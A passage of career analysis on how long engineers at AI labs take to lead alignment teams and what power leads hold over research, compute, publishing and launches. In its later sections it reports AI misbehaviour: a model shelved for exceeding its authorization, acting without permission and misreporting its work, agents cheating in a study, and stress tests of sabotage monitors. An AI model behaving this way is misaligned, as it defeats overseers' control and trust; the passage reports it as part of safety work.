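Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021, according to Engadget, which cited his LinkedIn profile. PYMNTS, citing Wired, reported that he started as an AI safety analyst and became head of safety systems three years later, when Lilian Weng left.

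The three years are approximate. Weng left OpenAI in November 2024, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If Heidecke joined in January 2021 and took over when she left, his rise took three years and ten months. But according to The Next Web, he had held the job for two years by July 2026, so he may have taken over around July 2024, while Weng was still there. If he did, and had joined as late as December 2021, his rise took only two years and seven months.

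He probably led a smaller team before that, because safety systems covered a lot of work and it would be unusual for OpenAI to give all of it to someone who had never run any part of it. The dates therefore show how long he took to reach a much bigger job than team lead.

His case is only loosely relevant to a research engineer, since it isn't clear what a safety analyst did at OpenAI in 2021. His later responsibilities were technical, though, and included rule-based rewards, which score a model's answers against explicit rules during training. So an engineering title isn't the only way into this work, at least for someone who joined when OpenAI was much smaller.

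### Neel Nanda: a few months

In a February 2023 episode of the alignment podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan said that Nanda was about to join DeepMind's language model interpretability team. Nanda expected to be an individual researcher. He told 80,000 Hours that the team's lead unexpectedly stepped down a few months after he arrived, and that he "kind of ended up" taking over. He gave no exact date, but he probably became lead within a year of joining.

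According to Wiblin's written introduction to the interview, Nanda had no management experience at the time. He would not have met the experience requirement in Anthropic's manager listings. DeepMind evidently cared less about experience when the candidate was already on the team, and it may not have had many other candidates.

Nanda had done a good deal of work elsewhere before his few months at DeepMind. Filan said that Nanda did several research internships after graduating from Cambridge, including one with Filan, then worked with Chris Olah at Anthropic and later did independent research. When Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025, Nanda had been in mechanistic interpretability for about four years, so he had roughly 18 months in the field before he joined DeepMind, which was a lot in a field so small and new. Measured from his start in interpretability, he took about two years to become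 a lead.

Nanda puts most of it down to luck. He also thinks people should accept opportunities that scare them, as long as not much can go wrong. That advice is sensible but only helps once an opportunity exists. If the previous lead had stayed, Nanda could have been just as willing and able and still have been an individual researcher years later.

As far as anyone can tell, he didn't begin as a research engineer, and MATS lists him as a scientist.

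Wiblin's introduction mentions Nanda's "four years at Google DeepMind", but Nanda joined in early 2023 and had been there for about two and a half years. The four years must refer to his time in interpretability. Anyone who worked backward from that phrase would conclude that he joined in 2021 and overestimate how long he took to become a team lead by about two years.

### Arthur Conmy: a research engineer whose lead post is easy to miss

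Conmy's career is the closest of the three to the one a research engineer would plan. His web page lists a mathematics degree at Cambridge from 2019 to 2022 and a software engineering internship at Meta in 2021. He then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, before going through MATS and doing independent research. In 2023 he joined Google DeepMind as a research engineer.

He already had a strong research record. He was first author of a 2023 NeurIPS spotlight paper on automatically finding the parts of a network responsible for a particular behavior. He was also the last of four authors on a 2024 paper at ICLR, another major conference. If the last author supervised the work, as is usual, he was supervising other people's research during his first year or so at DeepMind, perhaps even before he joined.

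By mid-2025, according to Nanda, Conmy was running a team that applied interpretability to deployed models. He had been at DeepMind for at most two and a half years, and probably about two, because he spent part of 2023 elsewhere.

The post fits his engineering work. MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, a profile from his time at DeepMind, describes him as one of the core engineers who first put probes into deployed versions of Gemini. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, for example to detect misuse. It isn't clear whether he did that work before or while leading the team.

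Neither Conmy's web page nor his MATS profile mentions a team of his own. His page, whose paper list was updated in June 2026, lists him as a research engineer for his whole time at DeepMind, and MATS lists him as a senior research engineer on Nanda's team. Nanda may have been using "team" loosely for a group that Conmy ran within Nanda's own team. Someone relying only on public profiles would conclude that Conmy had not become a team lead after nearly three years, although the interview indicates that he did so within two and a half.

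Conmy later switched to post-training, the stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, and has since left DeepMind. A newer version of MATS's *Arthur Conmy* lists him as a research engineer and member of technical staff at Anthropic and doesn't mention a lead post. He may be leading people there under a title that doesn't show it. But people can give up a lead post, and they may have to earn it again when they change companies.

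In the newer profile, Conmy says he finds it easier to steer a fellow's project than to teach someone to execute quickly from scratch. That fits the move from doing the work to choosing what work to do.

### The dated careers together

Three more people have dates good enough to limit how long they can have waited.

David Robinson joined OpenAI in 2023 as head of policy planning, and Mint reports that he got his lead post in safety systems in 2024. He may have led people from his first day at OpenAI, in which case he didn't wait at all. Either way, his career is weak evidence of how long an engineer would take, because he trained as a lawyer and had spent nine years as managing director of Upturn, an organization he co-founded.

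Andrea Vallone founded OpenAI's Model Policy research team during her three years at the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. She led research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental health problems. She became a lead by starting a team, so she didn't need an existing lead to leave.

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, as the OpenAI Foundation noted when he joined its board. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so he took at most about two years to reach that role. The company had very few people to choose from in 2017, an advantage that an engineer joining a lab now won't have.

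| Person | Entry role | First known lead post | Years between | How the post opened | Earlier research | Began as research engineer? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johannes Heidecke | AI safety analyst, OpenAI, 2021 | Head of safety systems, 2024 | 2.6–3.8 | Previous head left | Not known | No | PYMNTS; The Next Web |
| Neel Nanda | Individual researcher, DeepMind, about February 2023 | Interpretability team, probably within a year | Probably under 1 | Previous lead stepped down | About 18 months in interpretability, plus internships | Probably not | AXRP; 80,000 Hours |
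| Arthur Conmy | Research engineer, Google DeepMind, 2023 | Applied interpretability team, by mid-2025 | At most 2.5 | Probably a new team | About a year at Redwood, MATS and on his own | Yes | Conmy; 80,000 Hours |
| David Robinson | Head of policy planning, OpenAI, 2023 | Team in safety systems, 2024 | 0–2 | Not known | Career in law and technology policy | No | Mint |
| Andrea Vallone | Not known, OpenAI | Model Policy team | At most 3 | She founded the team | Not known | Not known | The Decoder |
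| Paul Christiano | Not known, OpenAI, by 2017 | Alignment research, 2017 | At most 2 | Probably a new area of work | Not known | Not known | OpenAI Foundation |

An average of the "years between" column would be meaningless because half the entries are upper limits, and Heidecke's is the time taken to reach a job well above team lead.

Vikrant Varma would be the most useful addition because he leads a team of engineers. Nanda said in July 2025 that DeepMind had started the team recently. Varma had co-written papers with the company's interpretability researchers in 2024, so he had probably been there for at least most of a year when the team started. Without his joining date, we can't rule out a much longer wait.

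Saachi Jain probably went from PhD student to leading safety teams at OpenAI in at most three years and four months. On her homepage, she describes leading the safety training team, which trains the models OpenAI releases to be safe and reliable. She did her PhD at MIT under Aleksander Madry, later head of Preparedness. The estimate assumes she was still a student in March 2023, the date of the CV on her page. She was already leading safety teams before her promotion in July 2026. But the date on a CV is weak evidence of when she changed jobs, and she had a PhD, which most research engineers don't.

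Tejal Patwardhan graduated in 2020 and was managing Preparedness by mid-2024, so her rise took at most about four years if she joined OpenAI after graduating.

The table omits other well-known leads because it requires confirmed dates for both joining the lab and becoming a lead. Platformer gives the exact day in September 2024 when Sam Altman announced Joshua Achiam's team, but that date alone doesn't show how long Achiam took to become a lead. Mia Glaese, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger are also missing because their lead roles are easier to confirm than the dates they joined.

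### Why the table makes the wait look short

The table includes only people who became leads, so it leaves out engineers who joined the same teams at the same time and were never promoted. Nanda, Conmy and Varma worked in a group that had 30 to 50 people in August 2024. Estimating the usual wait there would require knowing when the other 27 or more people joined and whether any of them ever led a team.

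People who left are even harder to find. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the departures of AGI safety staff from OpenAI that year looked like "people sort of individually giving up". Some of the 14 or so who left had been leads, but most probably hadn't. Kokotajlo was there from 2022 to 2024, so he spent about two years without a lead post, assuming he never had one. Few of the others have public dates for their time at OpenAI.

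Suppose five research engineers join a lab. One becomes a lead after two years and another after three. The other three are still not leads when last observed, after one, four and five years.

The two engineers who became leads waited 2.5 years on average. That figure would mislead a newcomer because it leaves out the engineers who had not become leads, two of whom had already waited longer than either lead did.

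A survival estimate includes all five engineers, each for as long as their career history is known. The name comes from medical studies, where some patients are still alive when the study ends. For each year, the share of engineers still under observation who weren't promoted is calculated, and these shares are multiplied together to estimate the proportion not yet promoted.

| Year | Engineers under observation, not yet leads | Promoted | Share who stayed unpromoted that year | Estimate still unpromoted |
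|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5/5 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 75% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/2 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1/1 | 50% |

The first row includes the engineer last observed at one year, but later rows don't, because nobody knows what happened to that engineer next. An estimated half of engineers are still unpromoted after five years. By the same estimate, engineers spend an average of 3.75 of those years without a lead post.

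Dividing the two leads by the five engineers gives 40%, which is simpler but treats the engineer last seen after one year as if they had gone all five years without becoming a lead.

If that engineer actually left the lab, 40% is the better estimate of the share of engineers who become leads there when some people leave. Of the five who joined, two became leads, one left and two were still waiting. The survival estimate of 50% describes what would happen if nobody left, and it assumes that people who leave had the same prospects as those who stay. That assumption could be wrong in either direction, since some engineers quit because they see no lead post ahead, while competitors try to hire the best ones.

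Five people are also too few for a precise estimate. By one standard method, the 95% confidence interval for the share still unpromoted at year five runs from 6% to 84%.

#### Why a bigger table wouldn't fix this

Collecting a hundred successful careers instead of six would still give a misleading average. The yearly chances of promotion worked out earlier for teams growing at different speeds show why. Suppose a large group of engineers joins on the same day, nobody leaves, each has the same chance of promotion every year, and someone looks at the group five years later.

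| Yearly chance of promotion | Share promoted within five years | Average wait of those promoted | Time until half are promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (no growth) | 6% | 2.5 years | 53 years |
| 4.6% (40% growth) | 21% | 2.4 years | 15 years |
| 9.6% (team doubles) | 40% | 2.3 years | 7 years |

The engineers who became team leads waited nearly the same time on average in all three rows, although the chance of promotion differs greatly between rows. If promotions are spread fairly evenly over five years, the average wait falls near the middle of that period, whether six engineers are promoted or forty. The average therefore mainly reflects how long the engineers were tracked.

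Most people on such a team would move to another team or company long before 53 years had passed, and they would be missing from the table too.

This problem is especially bad at frontier labs because they are young. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so by the end of 2026 nobody there can have waited more than about six years for a lead post. An engineer who joined in 2024 and gets a team in 2032 isn't in anybody's data yet. Rapid growth in the past few years makes the problem worse, because many employees have had little time to be promoted or to give up.

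The recorded wait can be too long for people who did become leads, because their first known lead post may come years after their real first one, as it probably did for Heidecke. This bias runs in the opposite direction to the one from missing people but doesn't cancel it, and the public record doesn't show which is larger.

### Getting a fairer sample

The author lists on a team's old papers are a better place to start than its current leads, because they also include people who didn't become leads. Conmy's page lists a 2024 progress update from DeepMind's interpretability team, with Nanda as first author. In a mid-2025 interview, Nanda identified only Conmy, among the next five authors, as running a team.

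One promotion among five people after about a year doesn't give a reliable rate. Some of the other four may have led something that Nanda didn't mention, and several may not have wanted to lead. But the sample at least included everyone at the front of an author list, whether or not they were later promoted.

In an afternoon, an engineer comparing two teams could list everyone at the lab who co-wrote each team's papers from about three years ago, leaving out fellows and university co-authors, and look up what those people do now. The list should include people who have left the company and where they went, because a team whose former engineers now lead teams elsewhere may be a very good place to start. If someone's current role is unclear, a former colleague will usually know it.

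### Is there a typical wait for each entry route?

There are too few cases to give a range for any entry route. Conmy is the only confirmed research engineer, and he had also been through MATS, so his case doesn't show how long either route takes on its own. The others include one individual researcher, one analyst and one head of policy planning. None of the six is known to have come through the OpenAI Residency or the Anthropic Fellows Program. The fellowship only started in 2025, so any former fellow leading a team at Anthropic by December 2026 must have risen in less than two years and would necessarily be an exception.

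The cases give some reason to think that labs apply looser standards to their own people. Nanda had worked in interpretability for about two years when he took over his team, and Conmy had at most three and a half years of safety research experience. OpenAI asks outside applicants for its technical lead job to have at least four years in AI safety. This comparison covers only two people and is between different companies, but it still gives engineers a reason not to wait until they meet the criteria in a job advertisement.

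Three years is a reasonable point for an engineer to review their progress, though these careers give no reason to expect a promotion then. By that time, an engineer on a research team should have owned a project and supervised somebody. Anyone who has done neither should ask for both before worrying about the title. An engineer who has done both but still has no team should find out whether the lab expects to create another lead post in the next year, and talk to other teams if it doesn't.

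## How much control a team lead has over the research agenda

A lead's control over the agenda consists of six powers: choosing problems, hiring people, getting computing power, publishing results, getting methods into products, and influencing launches. A lead can have some of these without the others. For example, a lead may be free to study any question in interpretability but unable to get the chips for the main experiment, or may have plenty of chips but no permission to publish. So a candidate learns very little from hearing a lab call a team "independent".

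| Power | Who usually decides | What outsiders can see | What a candidate can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | The lead, within an area that a senior safety leader accepts | Whether the team's papers follow the lead's stated interests | Which projects the lead started or ended in the past year |
| Hiring | The lead or people manager picks the person; someone more senior approves the position | Job advertisements | How many positions are open, and who can cancel them |
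| Computing power | Research executives | Very little, apart from public pledges | What the team asked for and what it got |
| Publishing | Reviewers outside the team | Papers that embarrass the company; complaints from former staff | Which papers the company delayed or blocked |
| Methods in products | The people who own the model and the code that runs it | Papers and profiles that mention a method in use | Which methods are running, and how long approval took |
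| Launches | Executives, probably with advice from the head of safety | The outcome, but rarely the argument behind it | What happened the last time a safety lead objected |

The second column generalizes from a few cases, mostly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a particular team may work differently.

### Choosing problems and getting methods into products

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that Google DeepMind's safety team has "quite a lot of autonomy" over what it works on. If its members expect a risk to become urgent in six or 12 months, they can start preparing without waiting for a product team to ask. He values this because people who have to fix a problem while it is blocking a launch usually find shallower solutions.

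He said it is much harder to get a technique into a production model. This is partly because of the tests it has to pass, but the deeper reason is how large companies make decisions. In a company of more than about 1,000 people, executives delegate, and various people have the job of protecting particular interests. If they disagree about a decision, they escalate it to someone senior enough to settle it. A lead who wants to change how Gemini runs therefore needs agreement from people who don't report to them and may not care about the problem.

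The same structure leaves gaps that a lead can use. Nanda found that nobody's job is to look across the whole company for missed opportunities, though he had assumed that someone would already be making any change worth making. As a result, plenty of useful safety work never happens unless a safety team does it, even though nobody opposes it.

Written risk policies can also create demand for a team's work. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy list dangerous abilities to test for and thresholds at which the company should have protections ready. Nanda calls the effect a "managed crisis". He said that when Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered an early warning for offensive cyber abilities, there was suddenly a lot of energy for building protections. Google DeepMind's framework now also covers deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its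 developers' goals. A lead who helps get a risk into such a policy may not need to persuade each product team separately later.

Nanda gave the interview as a Google DeepMind employee and encouraged engineers to contact him about jobs there. He had little reason to exaggerate how hard it is to get methods into products, so that part of his account is easier to trust. His claim about autonomy is plausible, but he would be unlikely to say publicly if his managers chose his projects. That claim also describes the safety team as a whole. He claimed less for the people under him, saying he tries to provide "some research autonomy".

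Researchers who mainly want to choose their own problems may be better off outside the labs. Rob Wiblin put this view to Nanda, attributing it to Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Nanda answered that his team is much better placed than any outsider to get a safety technique used in Gemini. It can work directly with the models, and it knows which evaluations the product's owners care about, including some that aren't public. Both views can be right, because an outside researcher has more control over what to study than a lab's team lead but is less likely to change a product with the results.

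### Hiring

Nanda evidently had a large say in hiring Josh Engels, whom he recruited from a PhD program, but he didn't say who made the separate decision to approve the position.

Approval to add positions affects the agenda more than the power to reject candidates. A lead who can reject candidates but has no positions to fill can keep weak researchers off the team, but can't start a project that needs two more people. Suppose a team of four spends all its time on an existing monitoring project. Its lead may be officially free to study deception, but without new hires would have to stop the monitoring work first.

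A lead can partly get around headcount limits by supervising fellows. Nanda's 16 or so MATS fellows outnumbered his own team two to one, so much of the research he directed didn't depend on Google approving more staff. But fellows leave after a few months, and those outside the company probably can't work with its unreleased models, so they are good for testing an idea but much less useful for getting it into a product.

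### Computing power and the Superalignment pledge

The best-documented dispute over an alignment team's resources is about OpenAI's Superalignment team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team's co-leads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced that the company would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to aligning AI much smarter than people.

Computing power was central to the team's plan. Sutskever and Leike wanted to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then run it on vast numbers of chips. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems. Leike said at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

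#### What OpenAI promised

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20% it had pledged. The source gave three possible readings. The table shows how much computing power each would have required by the time Leike resigned, a little over ten months after the announcement, as a percentage of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The last column assumes even use within each year.

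| Reading | Years 1–3 | Year 4 | Due by May 17, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% a year | 20% | About 17% |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5% a year | 5% | About 4% |
| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 1–2% a year | 14–17% | About 1–2% |

Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team almost no computing power in its first year and still been on schedule. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem, not specifically to the team, and said it expected many teams to contribute. It could therefore have counted computing power that other teams used on the problem toward its promise.

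Even on the most generous reading, the 20% share would have shrunk as OpenAI grew, because it was based on the capacity the company had in July 2023. If total capacity doubled every year, that fixed amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

#### What the team got

Half a dozen unnamed sources told Kahn that the team never received close to 20%. It got a much smaller share through OpenAI's normal budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between reviews could ask for "flex" compute, but the sources said senior managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. Neither responded to Fortune's questions.

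The team still published research, including experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. According to one source, the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas. So the leads could choose their problems, but the executives who allocated chips strongly influenced which ones the team could study properly.

Sources disagreed about when the chip shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never came back to work. They said the team had then lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had been there from the start. If that is right, the team couldn't get enough chips even with a co-founder and chief scientist as co-lead.

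Leike resigned on May 17, 2024, days after the news that Sutskever was leaving. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) reported that he ended by telling OpenAI's staff he was counting on them to change the culture. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them. According to Daniel Kokotajlo, some were later able to continue similar work elsewhere in the company.

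OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike in a joint post. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They also wanted rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn read this as emphasizing models already in development much more than theoretical work for future ones. In the parts Kahn quotes, they don't say whether OpenAI had kept the pledge.

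That emphasis is defensible because work on existing models gives quicker feedback. But OpenAI had announced a different agenda ten months earlier, and the people who preferred to focus on existing models also controlled the chips.

The evidence that the team was short of computing power is strong, since Leike said so publicly and several sources agreed. Proving that OpenAI broke its promise is harder, because the promise was vague and the team ended in the first of the four years it covered. Leike and Sutskever would have been in a stronger position with a smaller share, a quarterly schedule and a named executive responsible for delivering the computing power, all of which a new lead can ask for.

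### Publishing

Miles Brundage, who ran OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until October 2024, said he left partly because the company's limits on publishing had become too restrictive for him. He accepted that a company needs some limits, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policies.

He also left because he wanted to work on industry-wide problems with more independence than an employee has, and because he felt he had done much of what he had set out to do at OpenAI. The company offered to support his independent work, so he doesn't seem to have left on bad terms. Because he had helped write the rules and didn't object to them in principle, his complaint is more persuasive than one from somebody who thinks companies should publish everything.

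Kokotajlo complained more broadly to Goldman of a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He also said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI's spokesperson called "rigorous debate" about AI risks crucial, which doesn't answer the specific charge.

Both men worked on governance and policy, so their accounts are weaker evidence about technical alignment teams. A policy paper can easily contradict what a company is telling lawmakers, which is less likely with a paper on how to find a concept inside a neural network. But a paper showing that a model deceives its users could be just as awkward for the company as a policy paper.

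Press reports in 2025 described tighter rules on releasing research at Google DeepMind. The safety team was still publishing summaries of its work in July 2026, so it can still publish a good deal. Outsiders can't tell whether the rules affect the team, because they can't see what the company held back or distinguish a six-month delay from a slow project.

A better sign of a lead's control over the agenda is whether the team publishes results that make its employer look bad. In its August 2026 study of automated researchers, for example, Anthropic reported that agents built on its own model had cheated in dozens of attempts. One such paper doesn't prove that leads at Anthropic can publish whatever they like, but if a team had published none in three years, that would be a reason to ask more questions.

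Former employees can say more if they are free to. Kahn reported that until May 2024, OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity if they criticized the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Silence from people who left before then is weak evidence that they were satisfied. Candidates can ask former team members whether they signed anything that limits what they can say.

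### A mandate to test the company's own claims

Anthropic set up its Alignment Stress-Testing team to test the company's own safety claims. This sort of mandate gives a lead a different kind of independence, because the team's job is to look for flaws in colleagues' safety methods, and finding a serious one counts as success. A lead on an ordinary team who spends three months trying to show that a colleague's method doesn't work may look obstructive.

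Suppose a lab says its monitor catches 95% of a model's attempts to sabotage code. A stress tester could train a model specifically to get past the monitor and see how far the figure drops. OpenAI's Superalignment plan included deliberately training misaligned models to check whether its methods could detect them. But the same team would have built and tested those methods, and a separate team has less reason to test them leniently.

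The mandate only lets the lead choose the question. To test the monitor properly, the lead also needs its code, the data behind the 95% claim, and enough chips to train the opposing model. The tests have to finish before the company relies on the monitor. Someone other than the monitor's owner has to read the findings, because the owner has a reason to call the test unrealistic.

A team lead also needs a mandate that holds when the team disagrees with the people who granted it. Someone considering the job could ask which of the company's claims the team has shown to be wrong and what the company did next. If there are no examples after a couple of years, either the claims were unusually accurate or the team hasn't been able to test the important ones.

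### Launches and the GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly for reasons other than deception. Saachi Jain said the model was less lazy than before but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and telling users what work it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, a Reuters story in The Business Times. The model could also start a task without asking permission, and it tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

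Alignment teams build tests for problems like these, so the case is encouraging for anyone who wants to lead one.

The case shows much less about Jain's authority, because the public accounts don't identify who made the decision. She may have refused to approve the model, and her refusal may have been binding. She may have advised against release and persuaded Mark Chen or Altman. Or the executives may have already wanted to hold the model back and asked her to explain why. Altman had joined calls to slow AI development earlier that month, so he may not have needed much persuading.

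The cancellation was also a smaller loss for OpenAI than abandoning the model would have been. InfoCity reports that the company plans to use GPT-6.1 Astra as the basis for further training and new models in the GPT-6 series. The company also plans to study what caused the problems. A team lead might gain more from that study than from the cancellation, since the study could bring people and chips to research on deception, which previously had to compete with everything else for them.

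Whoever at OpenAI decided to scrap Astra 6.1, the choice was apparently the company's own. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. The same worry applies to a safety lead, because if no outside body can stop a launch, the lead has only as much authority over it as executives have agreed to, and they can change their minds.

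#### Influence without a veto

OpenAI had released another model, GPT-6 Astra, 25 days earlier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with much stronger protections against harmful cyber use.

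OpenAI went ahead with one release despite the model's dangerous ability, but poor behavior prevented another. This may be because OpenAI could add protections to keep customers from misusing GPT-6 Astra's abilities, whereas it is harder to filter out a model's false reports about its own work. OpenAI hasn't given this explanation itself.

The cyber case also shows how a written threshold can give safety staff influence. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as an internal policy that sets precautions according to the risks a model presents. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber abilities in GPT-6 Astra after testing it. The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

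A lead whose tests feed into a threshold like that can have an effect without a veto, because the policy already requires certain precautions when tests give certain results. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had missed a bar, but no number for that bar is public. If the company has not agreed on a number internally, a lead would have to argue the case again for every model, against people who want to launch.

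### Questions to ask before accepting a lead post

Nanda says there is a big information gap between junior people and those who hire them. Candidates can narrow it by asking about specific events, because a manager can describe a generous policy that nobody has ever used.

1. Which projects did this team start or stop in the past year, and whose idea was each one?
2. How many people can I hire now, and who could cancel those positions?
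3. How much computing power did the team request in each of the last two quarters, and how much did it get? Who can take it back when a big training run needs chips?
4. What was the last paper that the company delayed or blocked, and who made that decision?
5. Which of the team's methods is running in a released model? How long did it take to get there?
6. When did a safety lead last object to a launch, and what happened?

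Candidates can ask someone on the team the same questions without the manager present, and also ask what they would change about the manager. If someone has a great reputation but the people under them complain, Nanda says, "it's a trap and you shouldn't go there."

A manager may have good reasons not to discuss a blocked paper or an unreleased model with a candidate, but they should still be able to say who decides such cases and roughly how often they come up. Headcount and the computing budget are easier to disclose, so vague answers about them are more worrying. Both are worth getting in an email from the person who controls them. An email isn't a guarantee, but it makes either side less likely to misremember what the lab offered.

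### Two invented offers

Suppose an engineer has two offers. One is to become "Head of Superintelligence Alignment" at a large lab, reporting to the chief research officer. The other is to keep the title "research engineer" but lead three people who study how to monitor AI agents.

| Power | Head of Superintelligence Alignment | Research engineer leading three people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Anything related to superintelligence | Monitoring only for the first six months, then open |
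| Hiring | No staff and no hiring budget; "coordinates" researchers on other teams | Three staff and one open position |
| Computing power | Requests from a shared pool each quarter | 64 chips for 12 months; only the head of safety can take them back |
| Publishing | Normal company review | Normal company review; two papers in the past year |
| Methods in products | No existing route | A product team already uses one of the group's monitors |
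| Launches | Attends launch meetings; no stated power | No role |

The second offer is the better choice for most engineers who want to lead research, because they could start an experiment in their first week and would have people to run it with. The restriction to monitoring is a real limit, but it ends on a set date.

Whether 64 chips are enough depends on the research. The methods in Anthropic's study of automated researchers each took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. At that rate, 64 chips could run about 3,000 attempts a day, which is plenty for work on small models but no use for changing how the lab trains its largest one. The engineer should also ask whether the team keeps the chips after month 12, since a project that takes a year to get going could lose them just as it starts to produce results.

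The head's job sounds broader, but the head controls almost none of the staff or chips the research needs. Each researcher the head coordinates has another manager, who sets their priorities and writes their appraisal. The head can propose a project on deception, but each of those managers can refuse to lend researchers, and the research executives can refuse the request for chips.

The launch meetings are the best reason to consider it. An experienced researcher whom the executives already trust could do a lot of good there as an adviser, even without a vote. An engineer who has never led a team probably doesn't have their trust yet, and would have no team to produce the evidence needed to earn it.

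The engineer could respond to the first offer by asking for two funded positions and a reserved share of computing power for a year. If the lab agrees, the choice becomes much closer. If it won't fund even one position, the engineer should judge the job as an advisory post.
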